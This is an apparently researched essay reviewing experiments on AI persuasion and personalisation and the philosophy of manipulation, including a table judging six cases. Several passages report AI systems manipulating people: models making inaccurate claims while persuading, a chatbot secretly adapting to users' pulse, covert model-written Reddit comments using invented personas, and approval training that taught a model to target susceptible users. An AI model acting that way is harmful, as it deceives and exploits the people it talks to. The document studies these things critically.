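In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) studied short social media posts for cancer charities written by GPT-4.5 and by humans. Some posts were personalised for groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity, such as older, religious, right-leaning men. Participants in the United States each saw six posts and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus.

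In the first study, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong sort of person did worse. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. The model's posts were the same in both studies, so the model had not become better at personalising. The second result may be chance, or it may be partly due to the new human writers, who were writing for people like themselves.

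The second study also measured how persuasive the posts were on a seven-point scale. The model's personalised posts scored 4.93, its generic posts 4.94, and its posts written for the wrong sort of person 4.55. On this measure, a charity would have gained nothing by personalising its posts with the model, and would have lost some persuasiveness whenever its data was wrong. Caffier and colleagues also list a 2025 study by Timm and colleagues as finding no benefit from personalisation.

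Yazan and colleagues tested a more everyday kind of tailoring with GPT-5.4. They asked 407 people to decide whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. For some people, it explained its points using their job, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might read about the barrier in terms of hospital work. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

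The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each made it less persuasive, although an assistant with both was more persuasive than one with either alone. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The assistant announced its tailoring with a line such as "Let me explain it based on your background", so the study is better evidence about obvious personalisation than about the subtle kind.

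A single session also can't show what happens when people use the same assistant every day. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had summaries of earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

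How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice, but the effects differed between the memory and questionnaire versions. The study didn't measure persuasion, but it suggests that daily use can change how people see an assistant even if it has no profile of them.

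### A chatbot that monitors the body

People have much less control over their pulse than over what they tell a chatbot. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could use bodily signals like this to persuade. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen from a list.

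In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each reply. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. The first of these conversations took place before the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read their signals, and the second took place after.

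While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over the whole study, people moved toward the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. (The researchers left out three conversations in which the person had started with a neutral opinion.)

These differences are large, but the study can't show that the body signals caused them. When the researchers switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt, so the two chatbots had different tasks as well as different data. The chatbot with signals also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which may have been more persuasive in themselves. A better test would keep the instructions and give some chatbots another person's heart rate. If those chatbots persuaded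 just as well, the listener's own signals would not explain the differences.

The sample was also small, and each person discussed a different topic in each conversation. Ratings fell after the researchers disclosed the sensing, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points. But disclosure always came halfway through, so people may just have become harder to impress. Matz and colleagues, by comparison, found that people's preferences did not clearly change when they were told that a language model had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

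One participant in the sensing study said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", referring to the chatbot and the signals. If this kind of sensing does work, people may not notice it even when they have been told about it.

### Language models against expert persuaders

A model can be very persuasive without knowing much about the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with increasingly skilled people. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information.

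The human persuaders included 132 members of the public and 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 contestants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

The models were more persuasive than every human group. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary persuaders did, 5.9 further than the canvassers, 5.6 further than the tournament's best performers and 4.6 further than the debaters. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

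The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the models, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what a model would have said at any point. The debaters then used more facts, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The gap between them and the models in the same study narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Normally, a model replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the models made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated the limited models much lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they had learned from them. Ratings for making people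 feel understood fell by only about half as much.

Across all the groups of humans and models, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is strong evidence that the models' advantage came from how much information they could deliver and how quickly. It does not separate the effect of speed from that of quantity, because the researchers restricted both together.

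In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. People may be poor judges of their own methods, but the result fits the weak results of deep canvassing in the 2025 experiment.

In the final experiment, people chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. The model had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

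### Does the machine find your weak spot?

The experiments suggest that language models persuade in a fairly impersonal way, by giving more arguments than any human could, and that this works on most kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues split their listeners into 49 overlapping groups, by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology, and the models clearly beat the human persuaders in 45 of them. Many people instead imagine a machine that studies you, finds the one thing you can't resist and uses it against you, and Nix sold his firm's services with much the same idea.

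Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that happens to move a given listener. If the third explanation is right, a model could address a listener's particular concern without knowing what it is, by mentioning nearly everyone's. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

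This is compatible with Kaptein and Duplinsky's finding that two appeals worked less well than one. They combined two reasons to trust the same advice, such as an expert's endorsement, whereas the models offered new facts about an issue, such as a figure for hospital waiting times.

Most people are also susceptible because they can't check many claims at once. In a conversation of typical length, 14 minutes, 37 claims would arrive about 23 seconds apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether listeners felt lied to. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

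Similarly, in the 2025 experiment, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably didn't add persuasive power, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. They seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. But anyone who believes them is still misinformed, whether or not we call this manipulation.

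These results don't rule out that a more personalized model would be more persuasive. Most of these experiments gave a model a few facts or one short conversation, and none trained it over months on what one individual had responded to. Williams and colleagues found, using simulated users, that training on approval can teach a model to single out susceptible people. If only a small minority can be led into something harmful, an average over thousands of participants may barely change, even though the harm to them is serious.

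### From paid volunteers to real campaigns

In most of these studies, people had agreed to take part and were paid. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without participants' consent. From late 2024 to early 2025, they secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

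For some comments, one language model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history, and another used these guesses to write a personalised reply. The users had not consented to the profiling or to the experiment. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish it.

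In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised comments received a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. By these figures, profiling people without their consent barely raised the models' success rate. The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign users to human or machine replies, and the models' invented life stories may have made their comments more persuasive. The forum is also unusual because people go there to hear opposing views.

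A political campaign must first get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both their 2025 and 2026 papers that long, information-heavy conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Campaigns already use language models to exchange text messages with voters, according to reports cited in the 2026 paper, but many recipients will ignore a political text or stop after one reply.

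The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from their experiments on political opinions, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A chatbot that talks to someone every week might sustain its effect, but these experiments did not test that.

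Suppose a campaign texts a million people and one in a hundred has a full conversation with its chatbot. If the chatbot is as effective as the models in the 2026 experiments, the average opinion among the million people shifts by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. Ten months later, about 0.02 points of that shift remain. If personalisation adds 0.43 points per conversation, as in the 2025 experiment, the initial shift grows by about 0.004 points. Doubling the number of conversations would add about 30 times as much as personalisation.

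A profile might therefore be more useful before the conversation starts, for choosing whom to contact or writing an opening line that gets a reply. Experiments that pay people to have the conversation can't measure that.

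## Is profiling a person the same as taking the objective attitude?

In most experiments so far, information about the individual added little to the persuasiveness of a good advertisement or a chatbot's arguments. Many people would still mind if a company profiled them. Their complaint may be less about the results than about how the company must see them, which Strawson's description of the objective attitude seems to capture well.

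### Signals, levers and mechanisms

Suppose the coat shop's website has a chat window, and you type that you can't buy the coat because you need the money for rent. If customers who mention rent tend to buy just after payday, the software can wait until then and show you the coat again. This would work just as well if you had made up the rent to end the conversation, as long as other people who use that excuse also buy after payday. A friend would have to consider whether what you said is true, but the software only needs it to predict what you will do.

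The shop's own lines are signals in the same sense. The record behind the best-seller line doesn't show whether the coat really sells well, or whether that is a good reason for you to buy it. The philosopher Claudia Mills described this use of reasons in a 1995 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A manipulator, she wrote, is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better.

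Mills had human manipulators in mind, but her sentence also describes the sampling rule fairly well. Her full definition is narrower, because it requires a manipulator to pass off reasons he knows to be bad as good ones. The coat shop may display only true and useful information, so it can share the manipulator's interest in levers without being dishonest.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) also uses the image of levers. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen uses a similar image in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), where he holds that the essence of manipulation is treating people as if they were machines, which he calls *mechanification*. A persuasion profile could almost serve as the operating manual, since it lists what gets a given person to act.

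According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cohen considers several features when judging whether an influence is manipulative, and no single one settles the question. They include whether the influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, whether it is hidden, and whether it departs from what people would expect in the situation. The coat shop example gives a mixed result. You can see the line about best-sellers but not why the software chose it for you. Your habit of following the crowd may or may not be a vulnerability, and many people now expect online shops to try this.

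Cohen also rejects the moral conclusion that people usually draw from the machine image. He thinks mechanification is not disrespectful in the way that treating someone as an object is, and that manipulation is often part of politeness. You might steer a conversation away from a guest's divorce without the guest noticing. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen denies that something so useful to social life could be fundamentally bad. He therefore supports the claim that a profiler may treat you as a mechanism, but not that this must be an insult.

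The case for calling profiling an insult is stronger when you can't answer back. If a friend keeps pestering you about the coat, you can say that you resent it, and the friend has to apologise, argue or risk the friendship. You can't easily complain to the shop about its third line, because you don't know that it was the third in a series. If you close the page in annoyance, the software records your protest in your profile as another failed scarcity appeal.

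A neighbour who behaved like this, noting which remarks got you to do favours and ignoring what you said in reply, would be taking the objective attitude toward you in a fairly pure form. The coat shop falls short of that attitude in one respect, because Bennett explained it as an inquiry into how something works, and the shop never tries to find out why best-sellers appeal to you. A trait profile is closer to what he described, because it at least contains a theory of what you are like.

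### Doctors and teachers predict people too

A teacher who expects a shy pupil to freeze in front of the class asks her the question privately. A public-health planner who forecasts that many patients will forget their appointments sends reminders. If predicting people's behaviour were enough for the objective attitude, almost everyone who does such a job well would routinely take it. This wouldn't trouble Strawson, who accepts that we can look at normal adults objectively to help us settle a policy. But it would make the charge against the coat shop rather weak, because the same charge would apply to the teacher and the planner.

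One way to separate these cases is by the purpose of the prediction. Strawson's psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions only until the patient can act from conscious purposes. Similarly, a teacher may predict which explanation of a proof will work on a pupil, but she wants the pupil to understand the proof, and a pupil who understands it can check it without her. The coat shop's profile has no such end point, and every sale gives the shop another reason to keep using it.

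Medicine also has harder cases. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon has to mention one of these figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia disputes the argument that, because no order is neutral, she can't be manipulating anyone by choosing one deliberately. It gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

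A surgeon who mentions the survival rate first because it will get her a signature is therefore acting somewhat like the coat shop, even if the operation is in the patient's interest. But the patient can still ask about the 10% who don't survive, and she would have to answer. If a hospital replaced her with an online form that showed whichever figure had produced more signatures from similar patients, the patient would have nobody to ask, even though the form might predict the response no better than she did.

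Calling the shop's view of you objective raises a further difficulty. Strawson says that taking an objective attitude toward someone involves seeing them as something other than a member of the moral community. But if you order boots and don't pay for them, the shop will hold you to the contract like any other adult, and it won't accept the line about the last two pairs as an excuse. So the shop manages you until you click the button and holds you responsible afterwards. This counts against simply equating profiling with the objective attitude, but it also gives you a reasonable complaint that if the shop relies on your judgement to make the sale binding, it owes you some respect for that judgement before the sale.

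### Guilt, gratitude and hurt feelings

Much manipulation happens between people who are emotionally involved with each other. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), begin with Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. They describe Iago as jealous, so he is hardly viewing Othello with the detachment of someone studying a mechanism.

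The philosopher Kate Manne gives a subtler example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells. Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who, she feels, give her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Her behaviour seems manipulative because she is so involved with her relatives. She thinks they owe her something, and making such demands on people is central to the participant attitude.

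A defender of the criterion can answer that we should look at the manipulator's attitude rather than at the feelings the manipulator uses. A shop that sends you a free scarf before asking for an order is counting on your gratitude, but nobody at the shop has to feel any goodwill toward you. Strawson makes a related point when he says that practices of praise and blame "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". When a friend tells you she was hurt that you forgot her birthday, you feel guilty because of something she feels. A charity that tests twenty subject lines and sends you the one that makes people like you feel guiltiest may give you much the same feeling, although nobody was hurt.

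This answer covers calculated appeals to emotion, including most of those a persuasion profile could contain, but it doesn't cover Joan's case. Someone could insist that part of her coldly manages her relatives while the rest of her feels neglected, and Strawson allows the two attitudes to coexist. But the only evidence for this hidden coldness would be that her gifts are manipulative. We would have to recognise the manipulation first and then infer the attitude, so the attitude could not help us recognise the manipulation.

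Marcia Baron, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, has a proposal that fits Joan better. She thinks manipulation can consist of wanting to get someone to do something while being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Joan is reckless in this way, though she cares intensely about the people concerned, and so is a shop that will display whatever sells to strangers.

### When a good argument is what works

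A profile can also help someone give you better reasons. Suppose a town council knows which residents own diesel vans and writes to tell them how a new pollution charge would affect vans. The council has used personal data to select these residents, but its letter gives them facts they need. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland accept that political microtargeting could even express respect for voters by speaking to them as citizens with particular values and concerns, but they doubt that it usually does.

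Critics of profiling can reply that a sender who selects reasons by their effect will give you good ones only by luck. The coat shop tells the truth only as long as the truth sells coats, and would switch to a false line if that sold more. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied support this worry, since inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Training a system only on such results would do little to make it accurate.

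But the reply works only if effect alone guides the choice. A barrister preparing to address a jury may throw out every argument that is false or irrelevant, then use what she knows about the jurors to decide which of the remaining ones to begin with. She wants to move them, and she has in a sense profiled them, but she won't say just anything that would work. Cohen likewise rejects a sharp line between respectful persuasion by reasons and disrespectful influence by softer means, because treating people as rational can involve some of both.

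The coat shop could copy the barrister by having someone approve a set of sales messages, check them against the stockroom and the sales figures, and let the software choose only among those that were true that day. The table of successes and failures might look the same, so you can't tell from a profile alone whether the people using it care about anything besides the response.

### Who holds the attitude?

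A Beta curve has no attitudes, so it can't regard you as a thing to manage. If profiling involves the objective attitude, someone or something else must hold it. The obvious candidates are the people who designed the system, the company that runs it and the system as a whole.

The designers may never have thought about you or even about people like you. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on a website. It could end up with methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even if the designers neither intended nor foresaw them. Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users.

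One proposal is to call such an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. An advantage is that this identifies people who can answer for what they did. It also fits Strawson's account of resentment as a response to indifference as well as to injury. You can resent a careless designer just as you can resent a driver who nearly hit you while looking at his phone. But the designer's carelessness is a failure to think about you, which is different from studying how you work.

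The proposal also does not specify how much care is enough. Standard tests did not detect the targeting in those simulations, so a designer could run them in good faith and still release a system that singled out susceptible people.

Other philosophers are willing to say that the system itself manipulates people. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson (2022) discuss whether we should speak of machines as manipulating us even if they don't do so literally, and whether to revise the concept of manipulation to suit our purposes. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* recommends a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. It contrasts algorithms with the ordinary case in which a man called Daniel sees another person, whose appearance has nothing to do with how Daniel is likely to react to it. The best-seller line, by comparison, is on your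 screen because of how you are likely to react.

Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains how an influence can be unintended without being an accident. A subscription that is very hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and this explains the design whether or not any individual meant to trap them. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk goes further, arguing that an injustice can explain manipulated behaviour, so that a mere tool can manipulate. These accounts are useful for finding and stopping harmful systems because they don't require establishing what anyone intended. But they don't show that the system holds an attitude, and it doesn't make sense to resent a function even if it explains some of what an attitude would.

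Sven Nyholm (2022), also writing in the collection, takes a middle position. He compares manipulation to emotion: a robot can copy the facial expression but not the inner experience. A machine can likewise do some of what human manipulators do, which he calls *manipulation-like*. He adds that machines can belong to teams that manipulate people. The machine may do most of the work, but humans set the goals, watch how well it performs and decide whether to keep using it. The coat shop fits this description, because its software selects the line and its managers chose sales as the measure of success.

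This brings us to the company, which seems to me the best candidate only if we are careful about what we are looking for. 

A company doesn't feel gratitude or resentment toward anyone, so the lack of these feelings can't distinguish a company that profiles its customers from a bakery that just sells bread. A company's attitude has to show in its policies, and above all in what it would do if people objected.

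Jongepier and Wieland take a test from the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, which says that you use someone merely as a means if you don't make your use of them depend on their genuine consent. They imagine a firm called Oxbridge Analytica that builds profiles of people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. One user, Frank, sincerely agrees to this because he likes the cause. The firm would have gone ahead without his consent, and its managers would laugh if they heard about it. Jongepier and Wieland conclude that the firm used Frank merely as a means, because what it did never depended on his consent.

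A company can't escape blame by hiring someone else to do the profiling. In another of their examples, a political party promises an advertiser a bonus for every extra voter and doesn't ask how the advertiser finds them. They think the party's ignorance is no excuse if it doesn't know about the microtargeting because it would rather not know.

Baron pointed out that it would be odd for someone to apologise for manipulating you by saying they hadn't realised they were doing it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use her example to introduce the view that manipulation requires intention. The same apology would sound normal from a company. Its managers may not have known what the system had learned, but they would still be the right people to apologise because they could change the system.

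### What scale adds

Strawson doubted that anyone could keep up the objective attitude toward normal adults for long, but a large company doesn't need anyone to try. The engineer may be thinking about a slow database and the marketing manager about this month's sales, while the person who answers customers' emails is kind to all of them. In their chapter of the collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt suggest that online manipulation aimed at keeping people engaged emerges from an arrangement as a whole and can't be traced to any one person's intentions.

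Scale also changes what the company is responding to. On your first visit, the coat shop's estimates for you are based entirely on other customers. The software treats you as a member of a group of people who respond in a certain way, although the members have never met and don't know the group exists. It later takes your own behaviour into account, but never your opinion of the estimate.

Being profiled by a shop is in some ways less insulting than the same treatment from someone you know. If you found out that a friend kept a notebook of which guilt trips worked on you, you might end the friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. A shop that has never claimed to be your friend has fewer terms to violate. Managing many customers in a million small ways may therefore amount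 to a million small wrongs.

Repairing the relationship is harder, however, when a system has profiled you. Strawson explains that asking for forgiveness partly means admitting that your action showed an attitude the other person could properly resent, and giving up that attitude for the future. The person who forgives accepts this and lets go of the resentment. A friend who keeps notes on you can do all of that, but it may be unclear who could admit anything on behalf of a system that has tested appeals on you. Jongepier and Klenk note that people who learn of online manipulation often feel confused, powerless or merely tired, whereas a human manipulator would have made them angry or disappointed.

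Targeting many people can also mislead them in a way that no single message does. In an example that Jongepier and Wieland borrow from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, a politician's profile of Alice suggests that she dislikes immigrants, and a profile of Bob suggests that he is progressive. Alice sees a promise to curtail immigration, and Bob sees a promise to fight discrimination against immigrants at work. The politician may intend to keep both promises, but each voter gets a distorted picture of the politician's priorities. At a public meeting, they would have heard both promises and could have asked which had priority.

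Scale makes the wrong worse for each person, as well as spreading it to more people, because they have no one to complain to and no shared message. But a company with a million customers need not have either problem. It could publish all its advertisements in one place and employ people with the power to change the system when someone objects.

### Necessary, sufficient or a warning sign?

Manipulation does not require the objective attitude. Some philosophers would deny that Joan is manipulating her relatives, since she doesn't consciously mean to, but nobody can raise that objection about Iago. In *Manipulation* (2025), Cohen gives a more general reason to expect such exceptions. He treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, which we apply using a set of criteria, none of them necessary.

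Taking the objective attitude isn't sufficient for persuasion profiling either. Strawson's examples of the attitude include taking precautions against a person and avoiding them. A bank that predicts fraud and blocks a customer's card is managing the customer but isn't trying to influence their decisions. A betting company could use a profile of people who can't stop gambling to make sure it never sends them an offer. This would be an objective use of their susceptibility, and most of them would probably be grateful.

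The objective attitude is still a useful warning sign if we look for it in a company's conduct instead of in its database. We can ask whether the company would withdraw a sales message that worked but was false or irrelevant, and whether anything would change if the person objected. The coat shop as described fails both tests. Its software would keep showing the message about the last two coats for as long as it sold coats, and you have no way to tell it to stop. The shop could fix both problems and still keep its profile of you.

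## When does using a profile become manipulation?

A company can use the same profile to explain a product to you clearly or to frighten you into buying it. Most people would call only the frightening manipulation. Philosophers disagree about why, and their definitions give different answers in less obvious cases. Here are six uses of information about a person:

- (A) A retailer advertises the same lipstick to extraverts with a line about dancing and to introverts with a line about quiet beauty.
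- (B) A campaign sends the burglar picture from Alexander Nix's sales talk to voters whom its software marks as anxious, although burglaries are rare where they live.
- (C) You tell a chatbot that you oppose a new bus lane because vans need to stop outside your shop. It answers with an accurate fact that meets your objection, which is that the plan includes a loading bay.
- (D) On its operator's instructions, the same chatbot makes up a figure showing that bus lanes bring extra customers to shops like yours.
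- (E) The chatbot secretly reads your pulse through your watch and speaks more gently whenever you get tense, so that you will come round to the bus lane.
- (F) A patient is so frightened of an operation that she hears little except the word "die". Her doctor, who thinks she needs the operation, tells her first that 90% of patients survive it, not that 10% die.

### Five accounts of manipulation

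Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how you think or feel, without your noticing, to steer you toward the manipulator's ends. A persuader, by contrast, appeals openly to your power to decide, and a coercer takes away your acceptable options. Manipulation often involves deception, but it doesn't have to. One of their possible examples is a message that Uber has shown to drivers who were about to stop work: "you're $10 away from making $330!" A driver may understand the message without noticing that it plays on a common preoccupation with reaching goals, even arbitrary ones.

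The main difficulty is that a lot of manipulation is easy to see. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) says that Susser and his co-authors would classify open influence as either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Nagging is hard to classify as either, because it offers no new reason and no serious threat. The definition also needs a limit on what counts as a weakness. Online advertisers nearly always hide how they choose their audience, so if every taste were a weakness, nearly all targeted advertising would be manipulation.

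According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow held in 1978 that people attempt to manipulate you if they try to influence your behaviour by deceiving you or by "playing upon a supposed weakness". This definition doesn't require secrecy. It also doesn't require the weakness to be real, which matters because profiles are often wrong. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were for targeting advertisements. An advertiser who used such a tool to exploit a girl's insecurity would be attempting to manipulate her in Rudinow's sense, even if the software had misread her mood.

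Rudinow says that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on their weaknesses, but he doesn't explain what the two have in common. He also doesn't say which susceptibilities count as weaknesses. Whether fear of burglars is a weakness, for example, may depend on how dangerous the street is.

Robert Noggle's *Mistake Account* (2025) holds that manipulators influence people by getting them to make mistakes. They may use tricks to produce a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt, or pressure to produce a faulty choice, in which people act against their own better judgement. For example, a parent may give in to a child's nagging for a phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

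But pressure doesn't always seem to work like this. Michael Klenk gives the example of Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in because he needs to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. Taylor may have sensibly judged that the room is worth it. A mistake account also depends on whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's standards. Werner objects with the example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. By Noggle's test, Egon could never manipulate anyone for his own benefit, because he never leads people away from what he thinks is ideal for them.

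Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, a view he sets out at length in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Manipulators choose a method because it gets them what they want, without caring whether it reveals reasons to you. One test is whether they would have switched methods if this one hadn't shown you any reasons. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talking without caring whether what you say is true. Manipulation on this account doesn't require an intent to mislead, so the account fits companies whose managers never asked what their software was doing.

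Klenk's account of manipulation is broad. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk counts this as manipulation, even though the voters have learned something true and relevant. He also counts some charm between lovers and much of what parents do with small children, and accepts that these can be harmless. So showing that something is manipulation in his sense doesn't show that it is wrong.

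Massimo Renzo (2025), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, holds that manipulators use your capacity to respond to reasons to try to make you respond badly. They intend you either to fail to do what you have reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. Their plan depends on your thinking, as Iago's depends on Othello drawing a conclusion from the handkerchief. But people have reasons of different kinds, and Renzo's definition doesn't settle which should count. For example, an appeal that gets you to give a charity more than you can afford may help you respond to your moral reasons while leading you to neglect your financial ones.

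### How the accounts judge the six cases

These philosophers did not write about the six cases, so the table applies their definitions to the facts given above.

| Case | Hidden influence | Supposed weakness | Mistake | Carelessness | Reason turned against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Lipstick for two personalities | Probably not: the targeting is hidden, but being outgoing is hardly a weakness | No: there is no deception or weakness | No, unless the line makes the lipstick seem better than it is | Yes, if the retailer cares only about what sells | Probably not: nobody plans for you to reason badly |
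| (B) Burglar picture for anxious voters | Yes: voters can't see that their anxiety is why they got it | Yes: the weakness is anxiety | Yes: the fear exceeds the danger | Yes: the campaign chose the picture for its effect | Yes: the campaign needs fear to distort voters' judgement |
| (C) Accurate fact about the loading bay | No: it openly answers your objection | No: there is no deception or weakness | No: the fact is true and relevant | Depends on whether an irrelevant fact would have done just as well | No: it helps you respond to your reasons |
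| (D) Invented statistic | Yes: you can't see that your trust is misplaced | Yes: it is deception | Yes: you form a false belief | Yes: an invented figure reveals no reason | Yes: you reason from a false premise, as the operator intends |
| (E) Secret pulse reading | Yes: you can't notice it, and it works on your tense moments | Probably: it treats tension as a weak spot | Only if the voice gets you to accept a poor argument | Yes, if any tone that won you over would do | Only if the designers want to dull your objections |
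| (F) Survival rate for a frightened patient | Probably: she doesn't notice what the wording does, though the aim is her own good | Arguably: the doctor works on her fear | No, if it corrects an exaggerated fear | No, if the doctor wants to help her understand | No, if the doctor wants her to weigh the risk properly |

The burglar picture and the invented statistic count as manipulation on all five accounts, while the accurate fact doesn't clearly count as manipulation on any of them. So we can judge some uses of a profile without settling the definition of manipulation.

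A small change to the case could end this agreement. Suppose burglaries near the anxious voters had doubled, and the picture came with the correct figures. The voters' fear might then be reasonable, so there would be no mistake and perhaps no plan to distort anyone's judgement. But the campaign would still have picked these voters for their anxiety without telling them, which is what concerns both Rudinow and Susser et al.

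How we judge the statistic also depends on the operator's instructions. Language models can make things up without being asked to, as seems to have happened in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If the model made up the bus lane statistic that way, you would still have a false belief, but there might be no deceiver and no plan against you. An operator who knew that the model often invented figures and released it anyway would still be careless in Klenk's sense.

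### Reasons, objections and aims

Noggle, Klenk and Renzo all connect manipulation with reasons, but Noggle finds the fault in the mistake you make, Klenk in what the influencer cares about, and Renzo in what the influencer intends. Suppose one chatbot may only choose from checked, relevant facts and another says whatever changes people's minds, but both tell you about the loading bay in the same words. Only Klenk's account treats these replies differently, and it seems strained to say the second chatbot manipulated you with a true and helpful answer.

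We can also ask whether you would object if you learned how someone chose the message. Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thinks an influence is manipulative if it has its intended effect only because you don't know how it works. We can test this by adding an honest explanation to each message. "We mention the loading bay because you asked about vans" would not weaken the message. "We are showing you a burglar because our software thinks you are anxious" would probably spoil the advertisement. The patient might even thank a doctor who told her, "I began with the survivors because I could see how scared you were."

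Objections are good evidence of manipulation, but they can't define it. You might object to the loading-bay reply because you never wanted the company to keep your messages, which is a complaint about data rather than manipulation. And someone who depends on a flattering chatbot might not object to anything it does.

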